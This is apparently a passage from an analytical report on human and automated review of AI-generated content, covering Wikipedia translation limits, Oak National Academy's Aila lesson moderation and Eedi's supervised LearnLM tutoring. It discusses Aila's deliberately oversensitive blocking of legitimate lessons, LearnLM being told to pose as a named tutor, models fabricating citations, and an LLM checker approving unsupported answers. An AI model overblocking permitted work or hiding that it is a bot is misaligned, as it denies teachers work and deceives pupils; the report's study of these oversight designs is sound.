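Other translation research suggests that many edits are matters of taste. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of translation into Sinhala, a language model classified 49.5% of the edits to literary texts as purely stylistic, and three native speakers checked a sample of its labels. Edits to news were mostly to punctuation and spelling. A correction may also fix a problem that the machine did not cause. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) reports on a study of 119 articles and was written by the founder of the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles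 with AI. About 26% of the corrections fixed weaknesses already in the source article, and only 5–6% of the errors changed its meaning.

Errors can also remain in text that nobody edits. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied how two groups edited French machine translations of 24 research abstracts. Experts in the subject made 417 changes. Of these, 132 were to text that was already correct, and 33 of those 132 introduced an error. The experts left 68 of the machine's 353 errors untouched. The other group, mostly translators and linguists, left 131 of 358. This suggests that the share of faulty passages that the Wikipedia rule let through could be well below 63%, but some of the passages people left alone were probably faulty too.

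Another complication with the Wikipedia figure is that the traces come from Content Translation, Wikipedia's own translation tool, which pushes users to edit. They may have made some of the changes partly because of that pressure.

### Wikipedia's limits on unedited translation

Content Translation estimates whether a person has reviewed a machine translation by how much of it they changed. It warns translators about any paragraph that is more than 85% unedited machine text. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a public issue tracker, its developers say the limits are meant to encourage people to review the initial translation. The threshold used to be 80%, but according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust default paragraph limit for MT from 80% to 85%*, that flagged too many paragraphs that people may have reviewed well. If a translator marks a flagged paragraph as resolved, the tool allows up to 95%,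 because the developers found that machine translation is sometimes exceptionally good.

The tool also blocks publication when too much of the whole article is unedited. The general limit was 99% when a Phabricator ticket proposed lowering it to 95%, which was already the reference value on mobile. Individual Wikipedias can have their own limits, and there are tickets for a stricter 70% limit on the Assamese, Indonesian and Telugu editions.

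The tool also decides whether to block an article, warn the translator or list the article for later checking based on how many paragraphs it has flagged and whether the translator had work deleted in the previous month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Simplify the system of limits to make it more predictable* points out that counting paragraphs causes false alarms in long articles, which are more likely to contain content such as mathematical formulas. Its proposal to use the overall percentage instead is still open. One developer doubts that the penalty for deleted work has much effect, since reviewers often reach a bad article weeks after its publication.

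A 2025 dispute shows the weakness of the measure. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Translator claims 100% of text of the article is not translated*, a Serbian translator complained that he had to make superficial changes to text that was already good. A developer replied that Wikipedia's communities did not want poor translations and that the tool could not assess a translation's quality. The hold may have been justified, since another Serbian speaker found mistakes in the text, and the translator said he usually corrected only the most noticeable errors before publishing and fixed the rest afterward. But the tool would have treated a flawless translation the same way.

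English Wikipedia's LLM translation guideline instead bars AI-translated text from articles unless a person skilled in both languages has reviewed it. This requirement is closer to what readers need, but much harder for software to check.

The OKA study suggests that the percentage of text changed says little about whether a translator checked it. Its translators changed 27% of the AI's text and left 73% as it was. If Content Translation measured text the same way, an article with that average would easily pass a 95% limit on unchanged text but fail a 70% one. Yet OKA's founder acknowledges that some published articles had fabricated citations and that some translators clearly had not read their own output. He estimates that well under 1% of 10,000 articles were flagged for such problems, though that counts only the problems somebody noticed and reported.

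He also says OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas, but 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* found a job listing that expected 5 to 20 articles a week. Wikipedia's editors responded to the errors by holding the translators responsible. An OKA translator who receives four warnings in six months for content that fails verification is blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

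### Review that advises and review that authorises

A guarded commit guarantees only that the procedure was followed, because neither a hash nor a count of edits can show that the reviewer decided correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that its records show what a reviewer saw and decided, but not what she would have decided if the evidence had been presented differently.

Approval can be a very poor sign of correctness when the reviewer is a language model. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, studied Lightcap, a system in which a language model decides whether to approve an AI-written answer and each approval is tied to the exact text. They tested the checker on 900 answers in which people had already marked any statements the evidence did not support. Using the largest of three models, the checker approved 291 of the 302 answers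 that contained such a statement. Binding those approvals to the exact text would only have ensured that the faulty answers were published unchanged.

With a simpler prompt, the same model checked only whether the evidence supported every factual claim. It approved just 41 of the faulty answers but held about a third of the good ones, compared with 5% for the original checker. It stopped roughly 250 more faulty answers than the original checker and made roughly 170 more needless holds. That is a far better ratio than in the hypothetical service with 1,000 drafts a day, where the strict screen made 70 extra holds for each additional fault it stopped. But a third of the answers here were faulty, compared with 4% of that service's drafts.

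One response is to let AI reviewers comment but not approve. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) applies this rule to scientific papers written with language models. AI reviewers can point out gaps, inconsistencies and unsupported claims, and recommend changes, but only the manuscript owner, a person, can authorise the methods, evidence, claims and final release. The owner has eight gates to pass, from the paper's scope to its submission, and one of them is for accepting or overruling the AI reviewers' advice.

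Paper Pilot is also more lenient than a guarded commit about changes after approval. It lets edits for clarity go ahead, but a new number, comparison, citation or interpretation sends the changed content back through the evidence checks. This would avoid holding text over a stray comma, but someone has to judge whether an edit has changed a claim, whereas comparing two hashes requires no judgment. In the worksheet, replacing "3/8" with "0.4" looks like a tiny edit but reverses the answer.

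Paper Pilot currently relies on instructions to the model and the owner's discipline, and no separate component controls publication. In its main test, two commercial models wrote literature reviews on six topics, two of which the supplied papers did not cover. The models fabricated up to 25% of their citations without the system's rules, but under the rules they fabricated none and marked the gaps instead. No person approved or rejected anything during the test, so it supports the drafting rules but provides little evidence about the value of the owner's approval.

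Advice can also become authorisation in practice if the owner always follows it, and automation bias makes this a real risk. Paper Pilot's log records the AI reviewer's comments and the owner's decision separately, so an auditor could see how often the two differ. An owner who never overrules the AI may have an excellent AI reviewer or may have stopped checking its work. The auditor would have to reread some of the approved claims to find out which.

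## Lesson plans: automated blocks and the teacher's check at Oak National Academy

Oak National Academy, a public body at arm's length from England's Department for Education, lets its AI reviewer stop a lesson plan, which is more power than Paper Pilot gives its reviewer. Only a teacher can put a plan in front of pupils. Oak publishes free lesson materials for pupils aged 5 to 16, and in September 2024 it launched Aila, an AI assistant that plans lessons with teachers. Over 10,000 people used Aila in its first two months and began almost 25,000 plans, according to *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise* (Benton, 2025).

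### How Aila checks a lesson

A teacher starts by typing a subject, an age group and a title into Aila, Oak's AI lesson assistant. Aila offers similar lessons from Oak's library as a starting point, then drafts the plan in sections, such as the learning outcome, likely misconceptions and quizzes. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official transparency record from December 2024, explains that teachers take part in every section because Oak did not want lessons "at the touch of a button". At the end, the teacher can download and edit slides, a worksheet and quizzes.

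Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe four safeguards in order:

1. Standing instructions tell the drafting model what suits the pupils' age and the national curriculum. A lesson on cannabis, for example, should cover its effects and the law.
2. Separate software checks what the teacher types for attempts to manipulate the model, and keeps suspicious messages from reaching it.
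3. A moderation agent, which is a second language model, checks what Aila has written.
4. The teacher reviews the material before using it in class.

The moderation agent receives the draft but not the teacher's request or Aila's instructions. This keeps a cleverly worded request from influencing it, but it also means the agent lacks any explanation the request gives for why a class is studying weapons. It scores each section against a list of categories on a five-point scale, where 5 means no concern, and gives a reason for each score. A lower score in a "content guidance" category triggers a warning to the teacher, who can carry on. A lower score in a "toxic" category ends the session, removes her access to the lesson and alerts Oak's staff.

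A 4 in a toxic category therefore has the same effect as the lowest score. Oak uses the five-point scale as a yes-or-no test, with the threshold set as strictly as the scale allows.

Oak has since added a category between these two. Searle (2025), in *Building AI that’s safe for the classroom*, announced a "highly sensitive" category for topics that Oak thinks AI cannot yet handle reliably. Oak National Academy's *Aila’s safety guardrails* now lists four outcomes:

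| Category | What happens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The teacher continues | Content that suits the age group and the curriculum |
| Content guidance | The teacher sees a warning and continues | 15 kinds of content, including practical equipment, outdoor learning, recent events, discrimination and violence |
| Highly sensitive | Aila blocks the lesson | 7 kinds, including first aid procedures, specific laws, conflicts ongoing since 2023, the history of homosexuality, and self-harm or suicide |
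| Toxic | Aila blocks the lesson, and repeated cases block the account | 6 kinds, including instructions for self-harm, making weapons and encouraging violence |

The highly sensitive blocks differ from ordinary moderation because Oak accepts that many of the lessons it blocks belong in school. It blocks first aid because a model might get a procedure wrong, and self-harm because a lesson might distress a pupil or carry an unintended message. The boundaries look hard to apply. First aid also appears under the health education warning, so a general first aid lesson might go ahead while one that explains a specific procedure is blocked. The self-harm category covers "any mention" of suicide, which, read literally, includes a lesson on *Romeo and Juliet*.

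### Why Oak accepts needless blocks

Clark and colleagues say they made the agent "oversensitive" on purpose. They expect it to show some unnecessary warnings and block some acceptable lessons, and think this is right because Aila's material may reach pupils as young as five. They plan to reduce false alarms over time.

The argument for caution based on pupils' age is strongest for the youngest classes. But teachers of five-year-olds rarely plan lessons on war crimes or drug law, so most needless blocks probably affect lessons for teenagers. Searle says the caution applies especially to younger pupils, but Clark and colleagues describe no separate thresholds by age.

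The agent should also block more lessons when teachers check them less carefully. A block at Oak, unlike a hold for review, keeps the draft from the teacher who would have reviewed it. Let p be the chance of a fault, L the loss and c the catch rate, as before, and let b be the loss from a block. Passing the lesson to the teacher gives an average loss of p(1 − c)L, so the agent should block when p > b/((1 − c)L). With L = 100 and b = 2, that threshold is 20% if teachers catch 90% of unsuitable lessons and 4% if they catch half.

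The calculation is different for some toxic content. Urquhart (2026) writes in *Choosing AI for your school* that opening an Aila account takes only a few basic details. Somebody who signs up to get instructions for a weapon would also be the person reviewing them, so c would be zero. A very strict block makes sense for that content, but less so for a history lesson that a teacher will read anyway, where a warning keeps most of the protection with almost no downside.

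### How often Aila blocks a good lesson

Clark and colleagues give no figures for how often the agent warns, blocks or blocks needlessly. Oak National Academy should be able to count the warnings and blocks because, under its *AI Safety Policy* (2025), staff log and review all of them and report on performance internally and to the board. Needless blocks are harder to count, partly because the agent checks each section as Aila writes it.

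For example, the agent may block a lesson as soon as it reads the title "weapons of mass destruction". The finished plan might have covered religious views of such weapons for 15- and 16-year-olds, a topic in a religious studies exam course. Given the whole plan, the agent may only issue a warning. But the block stops Aila from writing the sections that would have shown the lesson was acceptable, so a member of staff who later reviews the log sees little more than an alarming title.

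This also made Oak's own tests misleading at first. Its researchers ran the agent on finished lessons and often got different categories from those it had given during planning. They then fed it the lessons in pieces, as in real use. Another set of over 1,000 test lessons had a different weakness. Aila had written them without a teacher, so it produced the most conventional version of each topic, and the agent might treat a real teacher's version differently.

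Oak also tested the agent on lessons users had made. There were 45,000 of these by the time of the paper, and Searle mentions a sample of over 10,000. The reviews found problems with lessons on events after the model's training, such as the 2024 American election, and on topics outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills. The warnings now include "recent content" and "outdoor learning", so the reviews seem to have changed the categories. A school still can't tell from the reviews what share of legitimate lessons Aila will refuse.

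### What a block costs a teacher

A teacher whose lesson is blocked can still write it herself. One secondary teacher told Oak's researchers that planning a lesson took about half an hour from scratch and 5 to 10 minutes with Aila. By that account, a block adds 20 to 25 minutes to her work, plus any time already spent on the lost draft. This is a much smaller loss than a patient's when advice doesn't arrive, and pupils may never notice.

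A toxic block takes up a teacher's time and can also put her account at risk. At the launch, Roberts (2024) said in *Aila's safety guardrails explained* that Oak would suspend the account of anyone who created three or more toxic lessons. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's decisions are not always consistent, so a teacher with a legitimate lesson has some reason to try again, but each retry could bring her closer to suspension. She sees an explanation of the block and can appeal immediately through a form, but the appeal helps with that lesson only if someone answers before she has to teach it.

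Blocking may also make lessons less safe. Oak's help page suggests good alternatives for some blocked topics, such as the British Red Cross for first aid. But a teacher in a hurry could easily paste the same title into a general chatbot, which would give her the lesson without Oak's warnings or its library. If many teachers do this, blocking a first aid lesson could mean that more wrong procedures reach classrooms. Nobody seems to have measured how often teachers do this.

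English government standards put little pressure on Oak to find out how much acceptable content its filters block. In the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (updated January 2026), the rules on filtering and monitoring apply to products that pupils use themselves. Tools for teachers must still meet standards on security, testing and governance, including a formal complaints mechanism. Under the filtering rules, filters should reliably stop harmful content, but there is no limit on how much acceptable content they may also stop.

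Under the standards, filters on products for pupils should consider the conversation's context. Oak's agent deliberately ignores that context, so the design might need to change if Oak used it in a tool for pupils. Urquhart argues that Aila exceeds the standards, partly because it filters content even though the filtering rules are meant for other products. That argument is fair, at least for harmful content.

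The government may soon check such claims. In November 2026 ministers announced a certification scheme for education technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that joining may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for special educational needs, and school information systems (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

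### Whether teachers check what they download

Oak's policy describes teachers as the "final gatekeepers" and requires them to review AI-generated content before using it. The section-by-section design gives them several chances to do so, but Oak cannot tell whether a teacher reads the downloaded slides before the lesson.

The best evidence on Aila comes from a randomised trial with 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials of teaching methods in England, describes it in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. For ten weeks in autumn 2025, one group could use Aila and the other could not, though both could use other AI tools. The Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the other group's 3 hours 19 minutes.

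In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, independent assessors found the Aila group's materials no worse than the other group's. Many teachers adapted Aila's drafts before using them, so at least some teachers were reading the drafts. The trial did not measure how many errors Aila made or how many the teachers caught. Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons, and use fell over the ten weeks, so the quality result is weak evidence about a school where AI drafts most lessons.

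A trial in Turkey gives more reason for concern. KESQ's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) reports that researchers gave a random selection of 193 teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant built around the national curriculum. Average exam results did not change, but pupils whose teachers had the assistant found lessons less enjoyable and less interesting. Those whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on external exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that strong teachers revise the AI's drafts while weak ones use them as they are. His team did not observe lessons or examine the materials, so this is a guess, though it fits the results.

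Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, similarly warns in *AI Teacher Assistants* that new teachers may be comfortable with the technology but lack the teaching experience to judge what it produces. It recommends that teachers review everything, that schools give novices extra oversight, and that tools include points where a teacher has to pause and evaluate the draft.

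Extra oversight would use up some of the benefit, because the English trial found that Aila helped newer and less confident teachers most. If an experienced colleague spent ten minutes checking each of two lessons a week, that would take 20 of the 49 minutes the average teacher saved. The check may still be worthwhile, because the teachers who gain most from a draft are probably also the least likely to notice its faults. Urquhart acknowledges that errors may get past early-career teachers and non-specialists. Some teacher trainers use the problem as an exercise. One told Oak she has trainees criticise Aila's plans and decide whether they suit the class.

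### Directing the teacher's attention

Another option is to show teachers what to check first. *TEACHMATEGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes science questions in Bangla from a Bangladeshi school textbook. Before writing, the tool estimates how many of the concepts in the teacher's request appear in the passages it has found. If too few do, it writes nothing and asks for a more specific request. Afterward, a separate checker scores each question on how well the textbook supports it, how relevant it is and how likely it is to contain invented material. The checker lists the least-supported questions first and attaches a report, but never deletes or rewrites anything.

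The tool withheld questions for 12.5% of test requests, and for 31.3% with a weaker search method. These percentages would fit 2 and 5 requests out of 16, so they may be very rough. The researchers did not measure how many refusals were needless, but they note that a paraphrase or a badly scanned page can trigger a refusal. Better search evidently prevented some refusals without any change to the rule.

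The automated checks found formatting errors, for example in answer options and scientific notation, and an audit of 70 items found no invented facts. Three science teachers instead rated whether questions suited the curriculum, read naturally and used realistic scenarios. Without the checker, their average rating for fit with teaching aims fell from 4.90 to 3.25 out of 5, but realism fell only from 4.70 to 4.25. Textbook support can be checked by comparing two texts, while judging realism depends more on knowing the pupils. The checker doesn't alter questions, so the lower ratings presumably come from weak questions that it would otherwise have set aside.

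The tool works only with text, so it cannot write questions about a circuit diagram or a drawing of a cell, although these are standard in the national exams. A set of questions might therefore prepare pupils badly even if every question in it passed every check. A teacher who knows the exam would probably notice the gap, but a new teacher might not.

### Sorting exam questions by confidence

Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026), in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, let some questions skip the teacher altogether. A language model writes a multiple-choice question and states what kind of thinking it requires, such as recalling a fact or comparing two methods. A separate classifier then makes its own estimate of the kind of thinking and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system sorts questions like a traffic light:

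- Green: confidence of at least 0.90, a complete explanation and no sign of bias. The question goes straight into the question bank.
- Yellow: confidence of 0.60 to 0.89, a weak explanation or a minor warning. An instructor reviews it.
- Red: confidence below 0.60, a contradiction or a serious risk of bias. The system discards the question or writes a new one.

Of 500 computer science questions, 198 were green, 215 yellow and 87 red. Instructors reviewed 100 of the yellow ones, approving 38 unchanged, editing 41 and rejecting 21. At least 38% of the yellow holds were unnecessary, and probably slightly more, because some edits only corrected the model's explanation of its own question.

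With the classifier's evidence on the screen, a review took about 44 seconds instead of 64. At that speed, reviewing all 215 yellow questions would take about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with nearly 9 hours to review all 500 questions without the evidence. Most of the time saved comes from not reviewing the green and red questions.

The confidence score shows how sure the classifier is about the kind of thinking a question requires, but does not directly measure whether the answer key is right. A question that clearly asks pupils to compare two sorting algorithms can score 0.95 with the wrong answer marked as correct. The other checks might catch the error, but Yaacoub and colleagues report no human review of green questions, so the error rate among them is unknown. Instructors could check a random sample of 60 green questions in 44 minutes. If they found no faults, they could be about 95%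 confident that fewer than 5% of all green questions were faulty.

Needless rejections matter much less for Yaacoub and colleagues' exam questions than for Oak's lesson plans. If their system discards a good question about computer memory, it can write another in seconds without harming the exam, but a teacher who has to cover first aid cannot switch to another topic. Yaacoub and colleagues can therefore set a strict lower threshold, though they calibrated theirs only on computer science and recommend new thresholds for other subjects.

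### Reviewing a script before making the video

The cost of a hold also depends on when it comes. Kim, Baek and Kwak (2026), in *When Saying No Makes Better Videos*, built PedaCo, a system for making teaching videos, and put the teacher's review before the expensive step of producing the video. A language model writes a script, and an AI reviewer comments on it using twelve established principles of multimedia teaching. It might point out that scene 3 uses unexplained technical terms. The teacher can then accept the comments, edit the script or ask for a new one, as many times as she likes.

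Changing a sentence in a script takes seconds, but correcting a mistake in a finished video may mean making it again. Oak's agent also intervenes early, but it has very little to judge at the title stage. A full script is almost as easy to change as a title and contains nearly everything the video will teach.

Approving the script doesn't guarantee that the video will match it. Software can't confirm the match by comparing hashes, as it would for a worksheet, because a script and a video are different kinds of object. PedaCo therefore scores the finished video automatically on five measures, including whether the pictures match the narration at each moment, and the teacher can send it back to the script stage. This division of work seems sensible, since software can detect a picture that appears two seconds late and a teacher can tell that the material is too hard for her class.

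In a study, 23 educators gave videos made with the principles an average rating of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for videos made without them. The system also used the principles to write the scripts, so the improvement can't be credited to the teachers' review alone. The educators were briefed on the principles before rating the videos, which may have favoured the new ones, and the study didn't test whether pupils learned more.

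The educators rated production efficiency 4.26 out of 5, so the extra review did not seem to bother them. But they were trying it in a study, without a week of lessons to prepare. Kim and colleagues warn that teachers could develop "friction fatigue" in daily use, and a tired teacher can approve a script as carelessly as a finished video.

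## Live maths tutoring: approving every message or approving the rules

A teacher can check a video script the day before a lesson, but in a tutoring chat the pupil has to wait while someone reviews each message. Eedi, a British company that runs a maths platform for schools, and Google tried human approval in live tutoring chats in May and June 2025. LearnLM, a Google language model trained for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and a tutor had to approve each one before it was sent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial.

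### How the trial worked

Eedi's pupils work through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and Eedi has linked every wrong answer to a common misconception, so a pupil's wrong answer is a good indication of what they have misunderstood. The trial changed what happened after a wrong answer to the first question in a unit.

The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15, came from five schools and used the platform for about an hour a week. The researchers randomly assigned 91 to get prewritten hints about their mistakes and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group made a mistake, the platform randomly assigned the chat either to a tutor working alone or to LearnLM with a tutor supervising. The same pupil could have both kinds of chat, so differences between pupils had less effect on the comparison.

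Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs, often within the same hour. In a supervised session, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the misconception, with instructions to use short questions to help the pupil find the mistake. Tutors could approve each draft, edit it or write a new message, and had to keep revising until they would be happy to send it as their own. Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session. The researchers had told them that tutors might use AI support, but LearnLM had instructions to use a tutor's name and not reveal that it was a bot.

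### What the tutors changed

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. About 73 of the 926 edits changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Counting those as approvals raises the figure to 76.4%. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words.

Eedi's press release instead says that tutors approved 82.3% of drafts with no edits or with changes of one or two characters. This figure is probably an arithmetic error. It is exactly the sum of the 74.4% of drafts approved without edits, 5.5% for one-character changes and 2.4% for two-character changes. But the last two figures are percentages of the 926 edits, and those changes make up only 2% of all drafts.

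Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM often kept sending questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone, for example by greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before.

A per-message approval rate can make the drafts look more reliable than they are over a whole conversation. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. If each turn had one draft, and each draft had an independent 76.4% chance of needing at most a trivial edit, only 12% of sessions would need no more than trivial edits throughout. Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the true share is likely higher. Google built this version of LearnLM on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, and a current model might need fewer corrections.

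### What the pupils learned

The table gives the estimated success rates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Under the researchers' statistical model, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

| | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when retrying the same question | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Right at least once in the unit after getting help | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
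| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The last row is the best test of learning, because pupils had to answer a question on a new topic without help. They did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with a tutor alone (interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, so an advantage is likely, but the data are also compatible with no advantage.

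The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because only 74 pupils supplied the 704 tutoring sessions and the analysis does not seem to have accounted for repeated sessions with the same pupil, beyond adjusting for how well each pupil had done before the trial. The comparison also covers only pupils who began the next unit on the same day, so it can't show whether they remembered anything a month later. In the press release, Eedi's chief executive called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of this quality at scale. In its own newsletter, Eedi called it a small first study and said it was not definitive proof.

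### The missing unsupervised group

Every LearnLM message in the trial went through a tutor, so the 5.5-point difference is between tutors who had AI drafts and tutors who did not. To measure the effect of approval itself, the researchers would have needed a group of pupils who received unreviewed drafts. *Research Notes* from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, an education research programme, reads the results as a sign that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although no pupil in the trial used it without a tutor reviewing its messages.

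It isn't clear that approval improved learning. Without a tutor to move the conversation along, pupils might have got annoyed with LearnLM and given up. But some edits may have removed useful teaching. In one session, after a pupil got the right answer, LearnLM asked them to explain it in their own words. The tutor deleted the question and gave the explanation herself. That may have kept the pupil's goodwill, but explaining the method themselves might have helped the pupil with the next topic.

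A trial of Tutor CoPilot, also described by the SCALE Initiative, gives some reason to worry about such edits. The tool shows a tutor three suggested replies, and she can choose one, edit it or ask for more. Among 1,000 primary pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. These tutors were also ten points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and the researchers suggest that this better teaching produced the gain.

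Tutor CoPilot's design may also guard against automation bias, because a tutor has to compare three suggestions before sending anything. With a single draft and an approval button, a hurried tutor can send a message without making a real choice. No trial seems to have compared the two designs. Pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained the most from Tutor CoPilot, up to nine points. Ten of Eedi's seventeen tutors had taught for more than ten years, so a service with newer tutors might gain more from the drafts but catch fewer of the faults in them.

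In April 2026 Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it has 1,525 pupils in ten schools, and a tutor again reviews every AI message. Two groups have AI tutors, and the AI tutor in one of them receives more information about each pupil. A third group has human tutors alone, and a fourth uses prepared lessons and practice. According to the trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one group throughout and takes an independent maths test at the start and end. The trial should give much better evidence about supervised AI tutoring, but still none about what the supervision adds, because no group has AI tutoring without it.

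### Errors in approved messages

The researchers report no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One draft gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another included the word "triangle" in Chinese characters. Tutors corrected all five before the pupils saw them.

The tutors' record looks perfect partly because, according to the paper's methods section, the researchers searched only the edited drafts for errors. They first sorted these 926 drafts by the reason for the edit, with help from a language model and two expert tutors. They only counted the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, although the paper mentions an audit of all 3,617 drafts and Eedi's press release calls it a full audit.

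The figure of 0.1% is therefore correct only if tutors never approved a message with an error. Their catch rate is also unknown, because if they had missed five other errors, it would have been 50% and the published figures would be the same. The researchers could have checked this with fairly little work by having another teacher reread 300 of the approved drafts. If she had found no errors, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved drafts contained one, or fewer than 27 in total.

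Errors were probably rare, because LearnLM was given the correct answer and an explanation of the mistake, and the questions were school maths. But people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a low error rate does not show that the tutors caught the few that occurred.

### How long pupils waited

The researchers do not report how long pupils waited for messages. A pupil could cancel a session at any time, even before the first message, and immediately get the prewritten hint instead. The hint was a good fallback because it dealt with the pupil's particular mistake and needed no review. But the researchers counted cancelled sessions as hints and don't report how many there were, so the results for hints include any pupils who cancelled because they were tired of waiting.

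The researchers argue that this hardly affects the comparison between the two kinds of tutoring, because pupils who cancelled early did not know which kind they had. That is right if the first message took equally long in both. If tutors took longer to approve a draft than to type a greeting, more pupils might have left the supervised sessions, starting with the most impatient.

The best figures on speed come from a role-play after the trial. Six tutors did their usual work while six others pretended to be pupils and started a new session every minute. Each test ended when the tutor pressed a help button or a "pupil" noticed more than a minute of inactivity.

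| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Estimated sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per session | £1.00 | £0.86 |

Supervised sessions may have taken longer because pupils waited for approval, or because LearnLM asked more questions. Eedi's Bibi Groot says in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) that conversations were also longer in the real trial.

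The hourly figures are probably too high for both kinds of session. The researchers counted sessions at the moment a tutor became overloaded, then calculated how many she would supervise if she kept up that pace for an hour. With about eight drafts in each session, a tutor supervising 41 sessions an hour would have 11 seconds per draft, including time to read the pupil's message. That is long enough to spot an unwanted emoji but might be too short to check a line of algebra.

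Even on these figures, a tutor with LearnLM handles only 16% more sessions. The model costs less than half a penny per session, and nearly all the rest of the cost is the tutor's pay. A school that wants AI tutoring to be much cheaper than human tutoring therefore can't have a person approve every message.

### Approving the rules instead

Alternatively, a teacher can approve rules about what the AI may do, and software can check each reply, so that the pupil can get an answer in seconds. There is only weak evidence so far that pupils learn more from such tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the online education charity Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers had configured it to coach pupils rather than give answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a paper on the design of AI tutors, calls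 the evidence to date discouraging and notes that only 14.5% of pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The same paper describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints. Pupils who used an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. The hint-based tutor avoided this harm, but its users learned no more than the textbook group. Rules against giving away answers may therefore be necessary but not enough to make a tutor worth using.

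These results don't show that approving every message works better. Eedi measured success on the next question, which is an easier test than an exam. Its chats also began automatically after a mistake, so pupils did not have to ask for help, whereas many pupils left alone with an AI tutor hardly use it. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a Stanford review of the research, including one study in which 40–47% of pupils working independently never opened the AI platform. The review found that human oversight of an AI tutor improved engagement but not achievement. A supervising tutor may therefore do more good by getting pupils to take part than by correcting drafts.

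### A contract for group work

Ul Haq (2026), in *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation*, details how a teacher could approve rules in advance for creative group projects. Suppose a group is listing ways to save energy at school. Before the lesson, the teacher approves a specification, which Ul Haq calls an activity contract. It has four parts: the thinking pupils should practise, the teaching aim, the task and the group's ideas so far, and what pupils must produce themselves. The contract determines what the AI may do, and software applies it.

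In this activity, the AI could ask what kinds of ideas the group has listed so far. It could not suggest a competition between classes, because thinking of ideas is the pupils' job. It also could not pick one idea and ask them to develop it, because the group should make that choice. An instruction to "only ask questions" would not be enough, because the AI could still suggest an idea by asking "Why not hold a competition?"

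A reply has to pass a series of checks before pupils see it:

| Check | What it looks for | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Signs that a pupil may be at risk | The system alerts the teacher |
| Eligibility | Whether the AI may help at this moment | The model writes nothing, though a pupil who asked may get a prepared reply |
| Approval | Whether the contract fits the current activity and the setup has passed its tests | The process stops |
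| Guidance | Whether the approved teaching guidance fits the activity | The process stops |
| Form | Whether the draft uses a permitted kind of help | The system holds the draft and may try again |
| Function | Whether the draft does the pupils' work or makes their decisions, as judged by a second language model | The system holds the draft if the judge objects or is unsure, and may try again |
| Output safety | Unsafe content | The system holds the draft |
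| Final recheck | Whether the group has moved on since asking | The system discards the draft |

The final recheck can catch a problem that comparing hashes would miss: an unchanged draft that passed every earlier check may no longer be suitable if the group has moved from listing ideas to choosing between them. The system can then process the pupils' request once more. If the group has moved on again by then, the pupils get a fixed notice that refers them to the teacher.

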